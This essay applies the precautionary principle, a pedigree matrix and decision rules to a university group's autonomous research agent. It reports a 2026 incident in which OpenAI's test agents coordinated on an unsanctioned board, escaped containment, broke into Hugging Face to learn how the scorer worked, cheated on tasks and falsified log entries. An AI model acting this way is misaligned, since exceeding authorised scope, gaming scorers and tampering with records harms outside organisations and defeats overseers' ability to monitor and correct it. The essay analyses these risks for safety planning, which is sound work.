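Researchers sometimes seem not to know about a hazard only because they haven't asked people who do. *Ethical and Scientific Issues of Nanotechnology in the Workplace* sorts the evidence on hazards into four categories, one of which is "what we don't know we know". Scientists had long controlled people's exposure to radiation, drugs, biological agents and industrial dusts, and could have made more use of that experience for nanoparticles. Strand and Oughton distinguish partial ignorance, in which people know that they don't know something, from total ignorance, in which they don't know even that. Talking to someone from an older field may be the easiest way for a research group to turn total ignorance into partial ignorance. The group can then include what it doesn't know in its plan as a question.

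Ignorance alone is not enough reason to stop research. All new research involves some ignorance, so stopping for that reason would rule out all new research, including research that could reduce the ignorance.

### Scoring the evidence with a pedigree matrix

Once the group has a specific claim, it needs to assess the evidence honestly. Some philosophers interpret precaution as giving evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety, an idea that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Hans Jonas and his "heuristic of fear". Harris and Holm objected that this would distort people's beliefs and could eventually do more harm than good. It seems better to judge evidence by the same standard whichever conclusion it supports, and then to decide separately how much evidence is enough to act on.

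For the first of these tasks, Strand and Oughton reproduce a tool called the pedigree matrix. It is part of a system that Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990 for describing the quality of a number as well as its size. In this version, which is for evaluating models, users score a claim from 0 to 4 on six criteria.

| Criterion | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy: how close the measurement is to the thing of interest | Exact measure | Good fit | Well correlated, but a different thing | Weakly correlated | No clear relation |
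| Quality and quantity of evidence | Controlled experiments and large direct samples | Field data, uncontrolled experiments or small direct samples | Modelled or indirect data | Educated guesses | Crude speculation |
| Theoretical understanding | Well-established theory | Accepted but partial theory | Partial theory, with limited agreement on its reliability | Preliminary theory | Crude speculation |
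| Representation of mechanisms | Highly detailed model | Acceptably detailed model | Simplified model that lumps processes together | Grey box, with the workings partly visible | Black box |
| Plausibility | High | Reasonable | Some | Not much | None |
| Colleague consensus: who accepts the claim | All but cranks | All but rebels | Competing schools | Embryonic field | No opinion |

In an invented example, biologists claim that waste water from a new factory will halve the number of trout in a river within five years. They have counted deaths among minnows in a laboratory, which correlate well with trout deaths but are not the same thing, so the claim scores 2 for proxy. They also have a few small catches of trout from below an older factory, which score 3 for quality and quantity. Toxicologists understand how the chemical in the waste water damages gills, but ecologists disagree about how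 reliable theories of fish population recovery are, so theoretical understanding scores 2.

The biologists' model gets a 1 for mechanisms because it mostly fits a curve to past catches and shows only part of the process. The claim as a whole gets a 3 for plausibility because it is reasonably plausible. It gets a 2 for consensus because one school of biologists expects trout from the tributaries to make up the losses and another does not.

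The separate scores are more useful than the average, which is just over 2, because they show that the model's account of the mechanism is the weakest part of the case. Further study might help most there. Ideally, several people score the claim independently, give a reason for each score, and then discuss the rows where they differ. They should also score the opposing claim, that the trout will be fine, because even when a warning is poorly supported, the reassurance may be no better supported.

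The matrix rates the quality of evidence, not the probability of harm. An insurer's estimate of the risk of a house fire would score highly on most rows, even though a fire in any one house is unlikely. A stranger's guess that a particular house has a 90 per cent chance of burning down would score close to 0. A low score therefore does not show that a harm is unlikely. In a young field, it may show only that few people have studied the question, because an "embryonic" field can score no more than 1 for consensus.

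The classification does not provide a threshold either, because plausibility is one of its rows and the people who fill it in still need a test such as COMEST's to decide what to enter there. Strand and Oughton called many assessment methods of this kind somewhat theoretical and wanted more study of whether they work for practical policy. By 2009 researchers had tried such classifications on a few real cases, including genetically modified crops, radioactive substances and DNA vaccines.

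### What expert disagreement shows

A harm can be plausible under the Health Council of the Netherlands' test even if most experts dismiss it, so disagreement is no reason to set it aside. The number of worried experts matters less than their reasons. One toxicologist who can describe a mechanism and point to deaths in a similar factory gives the group more evidence than ten who have only signed an open letter.

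Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence, in which case sharing it should bring them closer together. They may also read the same evidence differently. For example, the Health Council of the Netherlands asks whether a change in the density of receptors in the brain is itself a harm, and how much animal toxicity studies show about people. The council attributes such disputes largely to gaps in knowledge, so further research may narrow them.

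Research is much less likely to settle a disagreement about values. Strand and Oughton relate that after the Chernobyl accident, the Norwegian authorities raised the limit for radioactive caesium in reindeer meat from 600 to 6,000 becquerels per kilogram, because the old limit would have effectively ended meat production in Southern Sami communities. A dispute about that decision would not be evidence that the harm is scientifically doubtful.

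Strand and Oughton cite research by Kvakkestad and colleagues indicating that, under uncertainty, scientists interpret data differently depending partly on their discipline and on whether they work in industry, government or a university. This does not show whose interpretation is wrong. A company scientist may have an interest in a reassuring answer but may also have seen unpublished data, and people may choose employers who already share their views. It is more useful to check how the experts framed the question, which data they selected and how they worded their conclusions, which are the three places where bias can enter an assessment, according to the booklet.

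In the example project, the people who know the agent best also want to run it. The reviewer should therefore ask at least one specialist with no stake in the project to judge the account of the hospital harm, preferably before the specialist hears the group's view. If they disagree, the plan should record each side's reasons and what evidence would change either side's mind.

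## How plausible the harms from fully autonomous systems are

In 2019, Norwegian researchers told NENT that worries about fully autonomous systems seemed contrived. The committee saw little progress in general AI at the time and noted that people disagreed about whether it could be developed at all. At the other extreme, it cited Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, who claimed that by 2029 AI would reach a human level of understanding and no longer depend on people.

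By the end of 2024, companies were marketing AI agents that divide a goal into smaller tasks and carry them out without direct human intervention (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, 2025). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. NENT's account of the evidence is therefore out of date, though this does not make every worry about autonomous systems plausible.

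### Levels of autonomy

NENT's scale of autonomy describes only its two ends, remote control and full autonomy, and most agents fall between them. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels, based on how much of a program's flow the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that does not affect what the program does next | The human |
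| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer has written | The human decides how functions work, the system when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | The human decides what functions do, the system how to use them |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to continue | The human decides which functions exist, the system which to use, when and how |
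| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system |

The agent in the example project writes and runs code, so it belongs in the bottom row. But elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". If the group's agent stays confined to a closed computer environment, it might not meet this narrower definition.

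Other definitions are stricter still. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels and reserves the highest for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent whose operator gives it a task would usually not qualify. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. They clearly are under the definition in the table above, since OpenAI's agents were writing and running new code in July.

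A critic who calls the harms speculative because "fully autonomous systems don't exist" may be wrong about the risk even if no current system fits that label. It would be more useful for the group to ask what its agent can do without supervision.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang take roughly this approach in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and where it operates. A very capable agent can work under someone who approves each important step, and a weak one can run unattended. In the example project, whoever runs the agent hears nothing until it reports back days later, and so is an observer at most. The group chose this arrangement, so assessing the model alone would miss part of the risk.

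Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They reviewed research and product marketing and considered how giving agents more control affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. Their argument is clearest on security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches the developers did not foresee.

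Mitchell and colleagues based this classification on reasoning and did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Their finding of "no clear benefit" from full autonomy is also open to dispute. They acknowledge that supporters of artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and that some people think it would have to be fully autonomous. They answer that people should keep some control over it anyway. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 17 months later.

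### Agents that act outside their scope

The worry about autonomous systems combines three claims: that agents act outside their authorised scope while researchers train or test them, that such agents cause serious harm to people outside the laboratory, and that humanity will permanently lose control of AI systems. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the third, and the evidence for them is very different.

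The July incident bears most directly on scope. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability and retrieve hidden data as proof. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), without any human directing them to, the agents communicated with one another, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

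The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and the reasoning text it generated.

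METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. Some agents noted in their reasoning text that the attack went beyond this. In one extract published by OpenAI, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution.

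Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that an agent cannot exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the intended way. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR and OpenAI describe the motive a little differently. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the agents gained no marks by continuing.

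The developer, the victim and the outside investigators agree on the basic events, which establishes that agents can leave their authorised scope during research. How often this happens is much less clear. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were a small minority. METR's transcripts cannot show the general rate, because OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the board.

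Other laboratories have had similar trouble. The Decoder, an AI news site, cites METR in writing that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, reported that its agents had escaped from isolated test environments to cheat on tasks. According to the article, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. It is hard to judge how often such incidents happen without knowing the number of test runs, but their spread across companies makes it unlikely that the cause is peculiar to one company's models.

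### Whether the test conditions explain it

A sceptic could object that the conditions were artificial, because OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and had used weaker safeguards than it applies to its public products. A group whose agent reproduces published papers might conclude that this is irrelevant to its own work.

The behaviour also appeared outside hacking tasks. In its review of earlier training, OpenAI found an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Its reasoning text included a question about whether this was allowed. OpenAI traced the first message from one agent to others back to a training run on 12 May, two months before the attack.

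Impossible tasks also arise outside hacking. Some published results cannot be reproduced because the data are missing or the original finding was wrong. An agent told to reproduce such a result would be in much the same position as the ExploitGym agents, with a goal it cannot reach honestly and perhaps several days to look for another way. The group should expect this to happen eventually.

The incident may also be stronger evidence of poor containment than of anything about the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and did not act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw in late May that agents were using the message board and the internet, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what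 this meant.

Better containment might well have prevented the attack, but that would not explain why the agents behaved as they did. A university group that relied on containment to prevent similar damage would also need reason to believe its own was better than OpenAI's.

In late July, Fortune (2026) gave a more reassuring account, reporting that the agents were not explicitly hacking and may not have considered their actions cheating. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The reasoning text that OpenAI and METR published a month later strongly suggests that the agents had some indication they were out of scope. Carreira's point still stands, however, because neither organisation reported that the agents set out to cause damage.

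The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these copies made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they were deceptive. It thought the summaries might be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed without disclosure. The evidence is therefore weaker for the details of how the agents cooperated than for the fact that hundreds of them took part.

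### Serious harm outside the laboratory

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, so the incident is direct evidence that agents under test can affect outsiders. It is weaker evidence of serious harm. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that there had been unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

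OpenAI gave a fuller account in August. Its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one, and obtained limited private data. They had also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. On the way, they had entered an application run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. OpenAI said that its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

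It would be hard to call this damage morally unacceptable under most of COMEST's criteria. Neither company reported any danger to life or health, and the loss seems modest, although nobody can fully take back data that has been public. The lack of consent matters more, because Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion caused by someone else's experiment.

The damage may have been limited mainly because the agents were looking for information about a scorer. They needed to read and copy it, and destroying files would not have helped. Full control of a server usually allows far more than reading its contents, so agents with the same access but a different task could have caused more damage. This is an inference that the July records can't confirm.

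Agents can also disrupt a service unintentionally. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, sustained activity by OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, and it stopped working. Such an outage is a nuisance in a research laboratory, but an agent that overloaded a hospital's system for retrieving test results could delay treatment. For the university group, this may be a more realistic route to harm than an agent that deliberately interferes with patient care.

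The attack by OpenAI's agents began on 11 July, but the company did not connect it to its own tests until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. NENT notes that in debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, "meaningful" human control often means that a person has enough time to intervene. A person must notice a problem before they can intervene, and the group in the example project plans not to check on its agent for days.

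In the group's account of the hospital harm, the agent logs in to a hospital server with a password it has found. Agents have now entered an outside organisation's systems without permission while pursuing an assigned task. That organisation was a technology company and detected the intrusion itself. Some hospitals might not detect one as quickly.

A single university agent may also be less dangerous. According to METR, the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, and OpenAI reported that the ones driving the incident used an extraordinary amount of computation. A university group would probably run fewer agents with a smaller budget, perhaps on a weaker model. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Companies' claims about the power of such technology deserve some caution, but if OpenAI is right,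 any safety gained from using a weaker model will be temporary.

Mitchell and colleagues add that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. They also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good argument for human checks on systems where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it provides little evidence that a research agent would ever interact with one.

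### Permanent loss of control

People can lose control of a machine for a short time without any advanced AI. NENT mentions a Boeing 737 that crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, after the pilots could not override a software error. People would lose control of AI permanently only if someone built systems considerably more capable than today's, those systems acted against people's wishes in important matters, and people everywhere were unable to correct them or switch them off.

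Forecasts of when such systems might exist differ widely. Kurzweil gives 2029. Adewumi and colleagues refer to speculation that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is only decades away. NENT recorded the view that general AI may be impossible. These are different kinds of statement about slightly different systems, so averaging them would be meaningless, but they make it hard to call the required capability either imminent or impossible.

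The July incident provides some evidence, on a small scale, that agents act against people's wishes. The agents also adopted goals from one another. In some cases their reasoning stopped referring to their own task and turned to what would help the group, such as finding information or gaining access. These goals are still some way from the independent objectives in Adewumi and colleagues' definition, because the activity grew out of an assigned test. But operators can't reliably predict what an agent will be doing several days later from the task they set.

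The evidence that agents could escape correction is much weaker. METR found that agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained deliberately false entries, but those METR found were small, obvious tests. The investigators did not see any agent succeed in changing the original records afterwards, but they could not rule it out.

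In his own summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. His example of the most severe cases was an agent that submitted a malicious change to a program and gave the change a misleading description. The tampering should concern anyone who relies on such records for oversight, but it does not amount to an attempt to escape human control permanently.

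People regained control in July. By the 19th the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company began stopping the test runs that day, and later quarantined the main model and delayed some of its training. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which is reasonable because it showed a danger without causing the worst of the harm. On its own, though, the incident is evidence only of a temporary and partial loss of control.

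Surveys of experts are weaker evidence about these harms than they seem. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result indicates that the concern is common among people who know the field, but not what they based it on, and such a catastrophe need not involve loss of control. The survey also predates most of the evidence about agents.

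### Scoring the three claims

The pedigree matrix, which scores the quality of evidence from 0 to 4, makes the differences easier to see. The scores below are illustrative.

| Criterion | Agents act outside their scope during research | Agents cause serious harm outside the laboratory | People lose control of AI for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Quality and quantity of evidence | 3 | 3 | 1 |
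| Theoretical understanding | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Representation of mechanisms | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plausibility | 4 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Colleague consensus | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The claim about scope gets the top score for proxy because investigators examined records of the behaviour itself. The evidence scores 3 because it comes from real events rather than controlled experiments. Researchers have an accepted but partial theory of the behaviour called reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The claim gets its low score for mechanisms because investigators can read an agent's reasoning text but cannot follow in any detail the process inside the model that generated it.

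For serious outside harm, proxy scores 2 because the known intrusion is related to what people fear but differs from it. The evidence about that intrusion is quite good. The proxy score already reflects the limited damage, so it would be unfair to mark the intrusion down again for that in the next row. Security specialists understand how an intruder can disrupt a service, but nobody has a good model of when an agent would do this, so theory and mechanisms both score 2. Consensus also scores 2, because people who accept that the intrusion happened can still disagree about how far to generalise from it.

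Permanent loss of control scores poorly on almost every criterion. A temporary escape is only weakly related to a permanent one, the rest of the evidence is largely educated guesses, and the theory is preliminary. The score for mechanisms is 0 because people have described scenarios but have no tested model of how one would unfold. Plausibility is scored as a range because giving a single number would require the scorers to settle the point in dispute.

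Strand and Oughton reproduced the matrix as a tool for evaluating models, and it fits a claim about the distant future rather awkwardly. The opposite claim, that people will always be able to regain control, is still worth scoring. The main evidence for it is that people have managed so far, with systems less capable than the ones at issue. That evidence would also score about a 1 for proxy, so this claim has no better support than the warning.

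### Prevention, precaution or neither

The risk that an AI agent will act outside its authorised scope now calls mostly for prevention rather than precaution, because agents have already done this and researchers know some of the conditions that encourage it, including tasks with no honest solution. How likely it is in any particular project is still unknown, so the case is less settled than that of asbestos. But a research group should still plan on the assumption that its own agent might do it.

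The precautionary principle clearly applies to serious harm outside the laboratory. Disrupting a hospital would be morally unacceptable, and there is a credible way it could happen. AI agents have already carried out some of the necessary steps in other settings, but nobody knows how likely the remaining steps are. This is what COMEST meant by a harm that is plausible but uncertain. NENT's hesitation about fully autonomous systems in 2019 is no longer a good reason to exclude such harm from the principle.

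The case for calling permanent loss of control plausible is partly legal. Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree on its probability. They point out that most experts who give such warnings think the outcome is too uncertain to dismiss but do not consider it likely. Their statement that the risk is "non-zero" is not enough to support their argument, because the same is true of the invented catastrophes in Manson's objection. The mechanisms they discuss, such as AI systems that improve themselves rapidly or have aims that differ from people's, are a better argument.

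In the July incident, agents pursued unauthorised goals, cooperated on them and tampered with records, which adds some support to the claim. The claim would then pass the Health Council of the Netherlands' test, which requires that some recognised experts in the field be concerned. It would also be more likely to meet COMEST's criteria than it was in 2019, because observations now support part of the proposed mechanism. The severity of the harm is also a reason to accept less evidence, as long as there is some.

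A sceptic can accept all these facts. The observed behaviour ended when people stopped the test runs, and evidence is missing for the step from there to an irreversible loss. A chain that includes superintelligence, aims opposed to people's and the failure of every attempt at correction looks too complicated, and too dependent on unknown processes, to do well under COMEST's test. The sceptic might add that people can extend any alarming trend until it ends in catastrophe.

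The case for a permanent loss of control is weak for the university group's own agent. It seems somewhat stronger for more capable successors to today's agents, because the disputed steps are then extensions of behaviour that researchers have seen. The group's table of harms already reflects this distinction, as its last row covers more capable agents that others might build with the same method. The group could mark that row as contested and write down what would change its view. The worry would become more plausible if an agent kept running after its developers had tried to stop it, and less plausible if capable agents built up a long record of reliably accepting correction.

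## Deciding how much precaution the evidence warrants

The university group has found at least one harm that is unacceptable and plausible: its agent could get into a hospital's computers and disrupt them. COMEST requires a response in proportion to the harm but gives no formula for calculating it. The group could run the agent now, run it in stages inside a closed computer environment, or postpone the project. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choices like this, and what the group should do depends on which rule it follows.

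### The decision table

"Hazard" here means that the agent, if left alone on the university's network, would seriously disrupt the hospital at some point in the project, and "no hazard" means that it would not. The payoffs are invented. Putting everything the group ought to care about, including the patients' interests, on a single scale is a strong assumption, and some critics of the rules are really objecting to that assumption.

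| Option | No hazard | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Run now | 100 | −1000 |
| Run in stages with containment | 80 | −20 |
| Defer | 10 | 10 |

If there is no hazard, working in stages lowers the group's payoff by 20 points, because containment and repeated checks slow the research. If there is a hazard, the agent misbehaves inside containment and the group loses some time and equipment. Deferring the research is worth 10 points in either case, since the researchers can do something else in the meantime.

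### Expected value

To find the expected value of an option, the group multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If the probability of the hazard is *p*, the expected value is 100 − 1100*p* for running now, 80 − 100*p* for working in stages, and 10 for deferring.

| Option | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 94.5 | 78 | −10 | −670 |
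| Run in stages | 79.5 | 78 | 70 | 10 |
| Defer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Running now therefore has the highest expected value if the probability is below 2 per cent, working in stages does from there up to 70 per cent, and deferring does above that. Working in stages is best over such a wide range because containment, on these numbers, removes nearly all of the loss and gives up only a fifth of the benefit. A group with slower or leakier containment would get a narrower range.

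Nobody knows what *p*, the probability of disruption, is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that adding up costs and benefits ignores who receives them and whether those people accepted the risk. If *p* is 1 per cent, running now is worth 89 points and working in stages is worth 79. The researchers get the extra 10 points, while patients who never heard of the project bear the 1 per cent chance of disruption.

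Simon Caney, also a philosopher, made a similar point about climate change, where the benefits of taking the risk go almost entirely to the people who take it. If his argument extends to other cases, people should treat a plausible violation of basic rights as if it were certain, provided they can avoid it without endangering rights in some other way. If disrupting a hospital counts as such a violation, the group may not run the agent now, however unlikely the disruption is.

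### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

A group that follows maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. In the table, the options' worst outcomes are −1000, −20 and 10, so the group defers. It doesn't need probabilities, or even numerical values, as long as it can rank the outcomes from best to worst.

Maximin can require far too much caution, though. Suppose better containment raised the staged payoff under the hazard from −20 to 9. The group would still defer, giving up a possible 80 to avoid ending with 9 instead of 10, even if the chance of the hazard were one in a million.

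Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
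4. The outcomes are realistic.

The project meets the last condition because the hospital harm is credible. It arguably meets the first, because any probability estimate would be unreliable. But the group cares a lot about the difference between 10 and 80, and a loss of 20 points in a closed environment is not unacceptable. Gardiner's version therefore gives the group no reason to defer when it could work in stages.

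The conditions would fit much better if containment were impossible and the group could do nearly as useful work with a supervised agent. If deferral were then worth 95, maximin would still favour it, but so would minimax regret and, for any probability above about 0.5 per cent, expected value. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel makes the general criticism that Gardiner's conditions describe an easy decision on which rival rules agree. They therefore give little guidance for harder decisions, where people have to give up something they value.

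*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his core precautionary principle matches people's intuitions about the central cases. It instead sketches a few precautionary practices from navigation and denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong.

A middle course is to give the worst case extra weight while still considering the other outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends versions of this approach based on a wish to avoid risk rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities. The simplest way to apply it to the table would be to double the weight of the hazard. The group would then switch from running now to running in stages at a probability of 1 per cent rather than 2, and from stages to deferral at 35 per cent rather than 70. The amount of extra weight is a value judgement, and it seems fair to let it depend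 partly on who bears the harm.

### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the payoff someone gets and the best payoff they could have got in the same circumstances. To apply minimax regret, the group finds the best payoff in each column, subtracts each payoff in that column from it, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if no hazard | Regret if hazard | Largest regret |
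|---|---|---|---|
| Run now | 0 | 1010 | 1010 |
| Run in stages | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Defer | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts a lost benefit as a kind of loss, which is why Chisholm and Clarke preferred it as an interpretation of precaution. It also requires more of a research group, which must judge how much better one outcome is than another as well as rank them.

Hansson disagreed, and illustrated the dispute with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would certainly do some harm to animals that drink there. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment will work, the lake will recover without it, or the lake will die either way. Hansson put the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Treating the lake could lead to both, for a total of −17, while the worst outcome of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. The largest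 regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for leaving it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson sided with maximin because he thought that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

For the agent, the difference between the rules depends on how the group describes what might go wrong. The table assumes that containment works, but OpenAI's containment failed. Suppose the group adds a third column for a hazard that escapes containment, with payoffs of −1000 for running now, −1000 for stages and 10 for deferral. The largest regret for stages is then 1010, the same as for running now, so minimax regret favours deferral. This holds however unlikely the escape is, because the rule does not use probabilities.

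Expected value changes much less. If containment fails in one hazardous case out of ten, working in stages is still the best option for probabilities between about 2.2 and 35 per cent. A reviewer should therefore be wary of a plan that relies on maximin or minimax regret but lists only convenient outcomes.

### When the evidence gives only a range

Suppose the group and an outside specialist agree only that the probability of the hazard lies between 0.5 and 10 per cent. Working in stages is worth at least 70 points anywhere in that range, so it always beats deferral. They still have to decide whether to run now instead, which is better than working in stages by 15 points at 0.5 per cent but worse by 80 at 10 per cent.

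The group cannot choose among these options by expected value alone unless it picks a single probability, and the evidence gives it no good reason to pick one. But it can compare each option's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. These are −10 for running now, 70 for working in stages and 10 for deferring, so a cautious group would work in stages.

Toxicologists do something similar when they set an acceptable dose for people. They usually divide the level that seemed acceptable in animal experiments by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and for other gaps in knowledge. They do this without claiming that people are 100 times as sensitive as animals. The group could likewise plan as if the probability were 10 per cent without believing that it is.

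How much the range matters also depends on the payoffs. If a disrupted hospital were worth −10,000 instead of −1000, expected value would favour running in stages over running now at any probability above 0.2 per cent, and the whole range would lie above that threshold. The group could then make this decision without narrowing the range, although a test that narrowed it might still be worthwhile.

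The philosopher Martin Peterson once proposed eliminating every option with any chance of an outcome below some limit, then using another rule to choose among the rest. With a limit of −100, this eliminates running now, and expected value then favours stages. But "any chance" is too strict, because containment could always fail, so the rule would eliminate stages too. The rule should count only outcomes that meet a minimum level of plausibility, as the precautionary principle does.

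### Proportionality in Steel's sense

Most official texts ask for proportionate precautions without defining "proportionate." The European Commission wrote that measures must not aim at zero risk, that a total ban is not always proportional, and that a ban is sometimes the only possible response. This is sensible, but it gives a research group little help in deciding how much precaution to take.

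Steel gives a more exact account, in which the principle is a form with three blanks: if an activity threatens a certain harm, and the evidence reaches a certain standard, people should take a certain precaution. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a different version of the principle. A precaution is proportionate if it passes two tests. The first is *consistency*, which means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also imply that people should reject it. The second is *efficiency*, which means that people should prefer the less burdensome of the consistent precautions.

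Steel would have the group start with a safety target, such as never seriously disrupting an outside service through its research, and count any failure to meet that target as the harm. The group then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results.

The least demanding standard, that a harm is merely possible, fails for the reason Manson gave: deferral could also cause harm, so the standard would forbid that too. A stricter standard requires a scientific account of how the harm would come about, and that some of the steps in that account have already happened. The hospital harm meets this standard and the harm from delaying this particular project does not, so the group can defer without contradicting itself.

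The group can consistently work in stages only if there is no equally good account of how the agent could escape. Such an account has existed for agents in general since July 2026, so the group has to show how its containment blocks the routes that OpenAI's agents took. If it can, efficiency favours working in stages, which loses 20 points if there turns out to be no hazard, while deferral loses 90. Otherwise, the group must make the first stage smaller or defer.

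American regulators faced this kind of choice in the 1970s, as Hansen and Tickner describe in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). Scientists had found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form cancer-causing substances in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. A rule strict enough to ban nitrites because of the cancer risk would also have forbidden the ban, because banning them would have raised the risk of botulism. The regulators instead lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the suspect substances.

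Steel's tests leave some of the hardest questions open. Somebody still has to choose the safety target, and his account seems to set no limit on what a precaution may require people to give up. If abandoning the whole project were the only consistent precaution, the principle would recommend it, unless doing so also caused the kind of harm in question. Steel partly allows for this by separating what the principle recommends from whether people should follow it in a given case. The Commission adds the missing test by asking for a comparison of the overall consequences of acting and not acting, including those without a monetary value.

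Precautions can also be useful when the hazard turns out not to exist. Chisholm and Clarke recommended measures with a second purpose, such as climate policies that also clean up local air. A full record of the agent's actions would help the group notice an intrusion and help other researchers check the results.

### Whether the principle forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle paralyses anyone who tries to follow it. He meant a principle that requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. A group that took this principle literally could not choose any of the three options. Running the agent now might disrupt the hospital, and so might running it in stages, if it escapes. Deferring might leave an error in a published drug trial that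 the agent would have found, and patients might suffer for it.

The economist Alan Randall replied that Sunstein's argument works only if every risk triggers the principle and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to serious harm, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. Delaying this project for a year would probably do little harm to anyone.

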